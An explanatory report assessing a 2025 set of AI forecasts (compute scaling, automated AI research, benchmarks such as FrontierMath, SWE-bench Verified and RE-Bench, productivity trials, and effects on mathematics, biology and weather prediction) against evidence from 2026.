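The somewhat optimistic participants also seem to have expected too little. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). This is close to what the two extreme optimists predicted for 2029. They also expected agents to automate half or more of their work, but the evidence for that is weaker. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, which is about half of what they had in mind (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude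 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Level 4 of Epoch AI's scale uses the same verb. So the most optimistic forecast currently looks the most accurate, at least for companies that build the models themselves.

Almost all the evidence comes from those companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the voluntary releases that outsiders depend on as patchy. These releases contain little information about academic laboratories or about how much faster whole research projects have become.

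The pessimists' reasons for doubting a large acceleration have held up better than their numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the overall gain. Four of Owen's participants had worried about this kind of checking. According to AI Brief (2026), Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes before they are merged, which could ease the bottleneck if the reviews are reliable enough.

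Doubts about the cost of agents now look less serious for programming. In MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, models rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. The best model scored 56% in June 2026. One attempt at one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600, while the hardest programs would take a human engineer weeks or months. Owen's participants worried most about agents that run their own machine learning experiments, which need far more compute than agents that only write code. Even so, OpenAI was willing to run agents on a large scale. By mid-August, according to Jungco, its researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

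## Forecasts of AI's effect on science by 2030

In *AI in 2030*, Owen examines software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, relying mainly on trends rather than opinions. Epoch AI projects that if training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, roughly 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform that many operations. Owen compares the thousandfold increase to the one between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023).

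Owen then assumes that models will keep improving at the tasks they are already getting better at, and asks how this would affect the people who do those tasks. The forecasts for science depend on whether compute can keep growing at its current rate.

### Objections to continued scaling

The most common objection in 2025 was that scaling had "hit a wall", which can mean several things. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to how well a model predicts text, might stop holding, but Owen found little public evidence of that. Useful abilities might also improve less than expected even if the laws hold, but GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were evidence against this. Owen accepts that each increase in scale is harder than the last because it takes more money, data, electricity and chips.

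Data could run short first. Training datasets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate developers could use up the public stock of human-written text around 2027. Owen expects them to turn to images, audio and video, which might enlarge the stock tenfold, and to synthetic data, which models generate. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Synthetic data is most clearly useful when a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, and its usefulness elsewhere is less certain.

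Electricity is a harder problem, because the largest training runs could need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than almost any single power plant produces. Developers can spread a run across several data centres and add off-grid gas turbines or solar panels with batteries. Owen thinks that power is unlikely to limit growth before 2028 and that the problem looks solvable after that.

Owen considers money the largest uncertainty. A cluster for the biggest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion. AI companies' revenues have been roughly tripling each year, and if that continued, they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify the expense. The argument is partly circular, because investors will fund larger models only if they expect them to be valuable, and the models can't become that valuable without continued funding.

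Owen argues that companies have a reason to increase training and inference compute together, although they might instead move chips from training models to running them. He says ten times as much training compute lets a model do equally good work with about a tenth of the inference compute. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same results by using 10 for each, which cuts the total from 101 to 20.

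So far, the supply of chips has grown about as fast as Owen expected. He predicted that the computing power of the world's stock of leading AI chips would grow 2.3-fold a year. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

However, training runs can't grow faster than the stock of chips forever. Epoch AI estimated that a leading run occupied about 2.5% of the stock in 2025 and concluded that there was room for growth. If compute per run grows fourfold a year and the stock grows 2.3-fold, that share rises about 16-fold in five years, to 40%. Several companies couldn't all train at that scale at once, and Epoch AI expects at least half of the capacity to go to inference. Longer runs or more efficient use of the chips would ease the problem, but Owen doesn't expect runs to become much longer.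 The trend therefore looks less secure toward 2030 than in the earlier years.

### Why Owen calls this a minimal baseline

Owen describes his forecasts as a minimal baseline because they include only tasks on which AI is already improving. He leaves out abilities that no benchmark measures or on which models still score at chance, though some of these will probably appear by 2030.

The baseline could still be too high if benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Owen answers that older benchmarks had the same fault, yet the models that solved them really were more capable.

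Owen declines to predict when AI will reach general intelligence, which he defines as the ability to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. Existing benchmarks may leave out the hardest parts of human work, so a model could solve every benchmark and still fall short. In 2025, models made things up, reasoned poorly over long documents and struggled to act independently in the real world. It was unclear which of these weaknesses more compute would fix, or whether they were separate problems. Researchers who estimated the necessary compute from the human brain or from evolution got very different answers.

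Reasoning models show how a new method can upset such forecasts. Researchers could already improve answers by using more inference compute, but doing so was inefficient until developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to reason. Scores on several benchmarks then jumped. Many researchers had foreseen the need for such a method, but they couldn't have predicted from a trend line when it would arrive. Owen gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task without measurable progress.

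### The forecasts by field

Owen gives dates for only a few benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | When models should solve it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real Python programs | 2026 |
| RE-Bench | Solve research engineering problems that take people about eight hours | 2027 |
| FrontierMath | Answer mathematics questions up to expert level | As early as 2027 |
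| PoseBusters | Predict how a small molecule binds to a protein | The next few years |
| ProtocolQA | Answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | By 2030 |

In software, Owen expects AI to fix bugs, add features and write difficult scientific programs from a description by 2030. He is less sure about open-ended projects, such as building a new database from a general list of requirements, which no benchmark covered well. If engineers still have to examine the code in detail, their time will limit how much agents can do, as several people had told him in the 2024 interviews. He worries less about cost, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least tenfold a year.

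The mathematics benchmarks are further from everyday work. FrontierMath requires answers that a computer can check, mostly numbers, and a model may sometimes find a number by brute force without the reasoning the problem's author intended. Owen therefore predicted an assistant that would develop proof sketches, find relevant results and translate proofs into a language that a computer can check. He thought it no more than plausible that AI would prove substantive results by itself before 2030. Fields Medalist Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years.

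In biology, Owen expects both specialised tools and general assistants to improve. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had already shortened some laboratory projects. Predicting how any two proteins interact was much less reliable, and further progress depends on data that only experiments can supply. Assistants based on language models should help with reading the literature, planning experiments and finding out why they fail.

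None of this will bring many new medicines to patients by 2030. A drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval, so most of the drugs approved in 2030 will have been in trials already when Owen wrote. He expects few if any of them to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025. Later gains could be large. According to one study he cites, the median time from the start of research on a new drug target to the first clinical trial was 28 years, and AI may shorten that stage. Better-designed drugs could also succeed more often in trials, where about half now fail at each of the three phases and roughly one in eight passes all three.

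Weather prediction was the most advanced of the four fields in practical use. AI forecasts already beat the best traditional ones by 10–30% on variables such as temperature and wind. Google DeepMind's GenCast produces a forecast in eight minutes on one chip, while leading traditional methods take hours on a supercomputer. Owen expects the main improvements in rare events, such as hurricanes, and in calibration, which means that events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Most of the obstacles involve data. For example, researchers may need permission to install sensors, and some readings arrive too late for a live forecast.

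### Will AI make researchers 10–20% more productive?

Owen also predicts that by 2030 AI assistants will make scientists at least 10–20% more productive in work that doesn't involve physical experiments. Because the gain applies only to those tasks, a biologist who spends half the week at the bench would get only about 5–9% more done overall.

Owen took the figure from software engineering because there were no comparable trials in mathematics or biology. He started from three field experiments by Cui and colleagues on programmers using the coding assistant Copilot. Six of the seven studies he considered found that AI increased speed or output by 20–70%. The seventh found a slowdown of about 20%, and Owen acknowledges that it may have used the most thorough method.

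The slowdown comes from a trial METR ran from February to June 2025 (METR, 2026). According to the programmer Simon Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, listed tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The design avoids a weakness of studies that count code or completed tasks, since AI can write longer code and programmers can split the same work into more tasks. But developers who know their code very well may gain the least from an AI assistant.

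METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the new data would understate the gain. Even so, developers who returned from the first trial appeared to work about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both estimates are very uncertain, and METR considers the new data unreliable. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but no equally careful study has replaced the one that found it.

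A few very productive days may not show up in an average. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public code for Codex, its programming agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The time estimates came from three AI models, and the code belongs to an AI company, so the result may not apply widely.

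The 10–20% estimate now looks like a cautious minimum for programmers, but it is still a guess by analogy for scientists, because faster analysis doesn't help much if they then have to wait months for new samples.

### Broad automation and automated AI research

Although most of the second half of *AI in 2030* is about science, Owen thinks that for years or even decades AI may add more to the economy by doing ordinary work than by advancing science. He relies on an analysis by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Formal R&D accounts for about 20% of recent growth in US labour productivity, which accounts for about half of economic growth, so R&D directly contributes only about a tenth of economic growth. Giving workers more equipment contributes about a quarter. By this reasoning, a large supply of AI workers across many occupations would raise output sooner than better research.

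Owen estimates the effect on GDP with a simple economic model. About 34% of US work tasks can be done remotely. If AI doubled output in a tenth of them, GDP would rise by 1–2%, and if it doubled output in half of them, by 6–10%. The gains are smaller than the speed-ups because tasks depend on one another. A company that writes twice as much software won't sell twice as much unless its sales staff can keep up. The model doesn't predict how long the change would take.

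However, past growth may be a poor guide to the value of automated research. Owen points out that hospitals become more productive when they buy MRI scanners, but that someone had to invent the scanners first. The historical shares also come from a period when the number of researchers grew slowly. If AI multiplied research effort many times over, R&D could contribute much more than a tenth.

AI research is a special case because its results can speed up further AI research. Whether this leads to runaway progress depends largely on whether better algorithms can substitute for more compute. Owen assumes the two are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. Under that assumption, a laboratory with a million automated researchers but no extra chips would soon run out of capacity to test their ideas. If better algorithms could replace chips, progress could accelerate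 through software alone, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025.

Owen's baseline leaves out this kind of acceleration, but he says it is difficult to rule out and could make his forecasts too slow. It is also becoming harder to test for. METR reported in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the company's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace entry-level researchers, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey is weak evidence because METR has found that developers misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their speed.

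### Forecasts that came early

Mathematics has moved much faster than Owen predicted. Shortly after *AI in 2030* came out, Epoch AI found that 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved by at least one model, but models still couldn't solve most of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the Tier 4 record from 19% to 31% by solving 15 of 48 problems, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the easier tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

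The older and newer scores aren't strictly comparable because in June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. OpenAI also had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of those problems and 50% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. Even allowing for the corrections, models solved the hardest tier before 2027, the earliest date Owen gave.

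AI has also begun to contribute to new theorems, which no benchmark measured when Owen wrote. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. The model also improved a term that had remained unchanged for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. Helping with a proof falls short of the autonomous work Owen had in mind, but these results already go beyond the kind of assistance he considered likely.

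Models also seem to be ahead of schedule on RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists success rates from METR's test runs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of attempts, its predecessor Opus 4.5 passed 62%, and GPT-5 passed 38%. These rates measure only how often attempts passed, while Owen extrapolated a continuous score and set full marks well above a typical human solution. The benchmark also has only seven problems. Models have therefore mastered the usual passing standard before 2027, but may not have reached Owen's full marks.

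### Forecasts that came true

Owen's prediction for SWE-bench Verified was about right, although the benchmark is no longer a good test. The best score was around 70% when he wrote. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best score of 80.9% in February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out why progress had slowed, engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which an older model, o3, had often failed. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required function names or checked for features that the descriptions never mentioned.

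That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model can't solve them by legitimate means, the highest fair score is about 84%, and the best model was close to that in February. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which can raise scores. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*, though it had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%.

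Newer tests show that much of programming is still difficult for AI models. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has agents carry out tasks through the command line, and 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, which tests whether a model can write clean code that is ready to merge. Models could therefore "solve" SWE-bench, as forecast, and still fail at much of a software engineer's work.

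Owen was also right that scientists would adopt general assistants alongside specialised tools. Bogaart and colleagues found that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as tools such as AlphaFold. They use the models to read the literature, write and code, among other things. This was his safest prediction, and adoption doesn't show how much time scientists save.

### Forecasts that can't be judged yet

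Most of the biology forecasts remain open. Models still do poorly on some harder tests of biological research. GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, but neither result shows whether models will solve ProtocolQA by 2030. The forecast about medicines is probably the safest of those still open because it depends mainly on how long trials take.

Owen predicted that weather forecasts would become better calibrated and give better warnings of rare events, but he didn't say what score, or by what date, would count as success, which is another reason these predictions are hard to check. Even a clear improvement by 2030 could fit many views of how fast AI is advancing.
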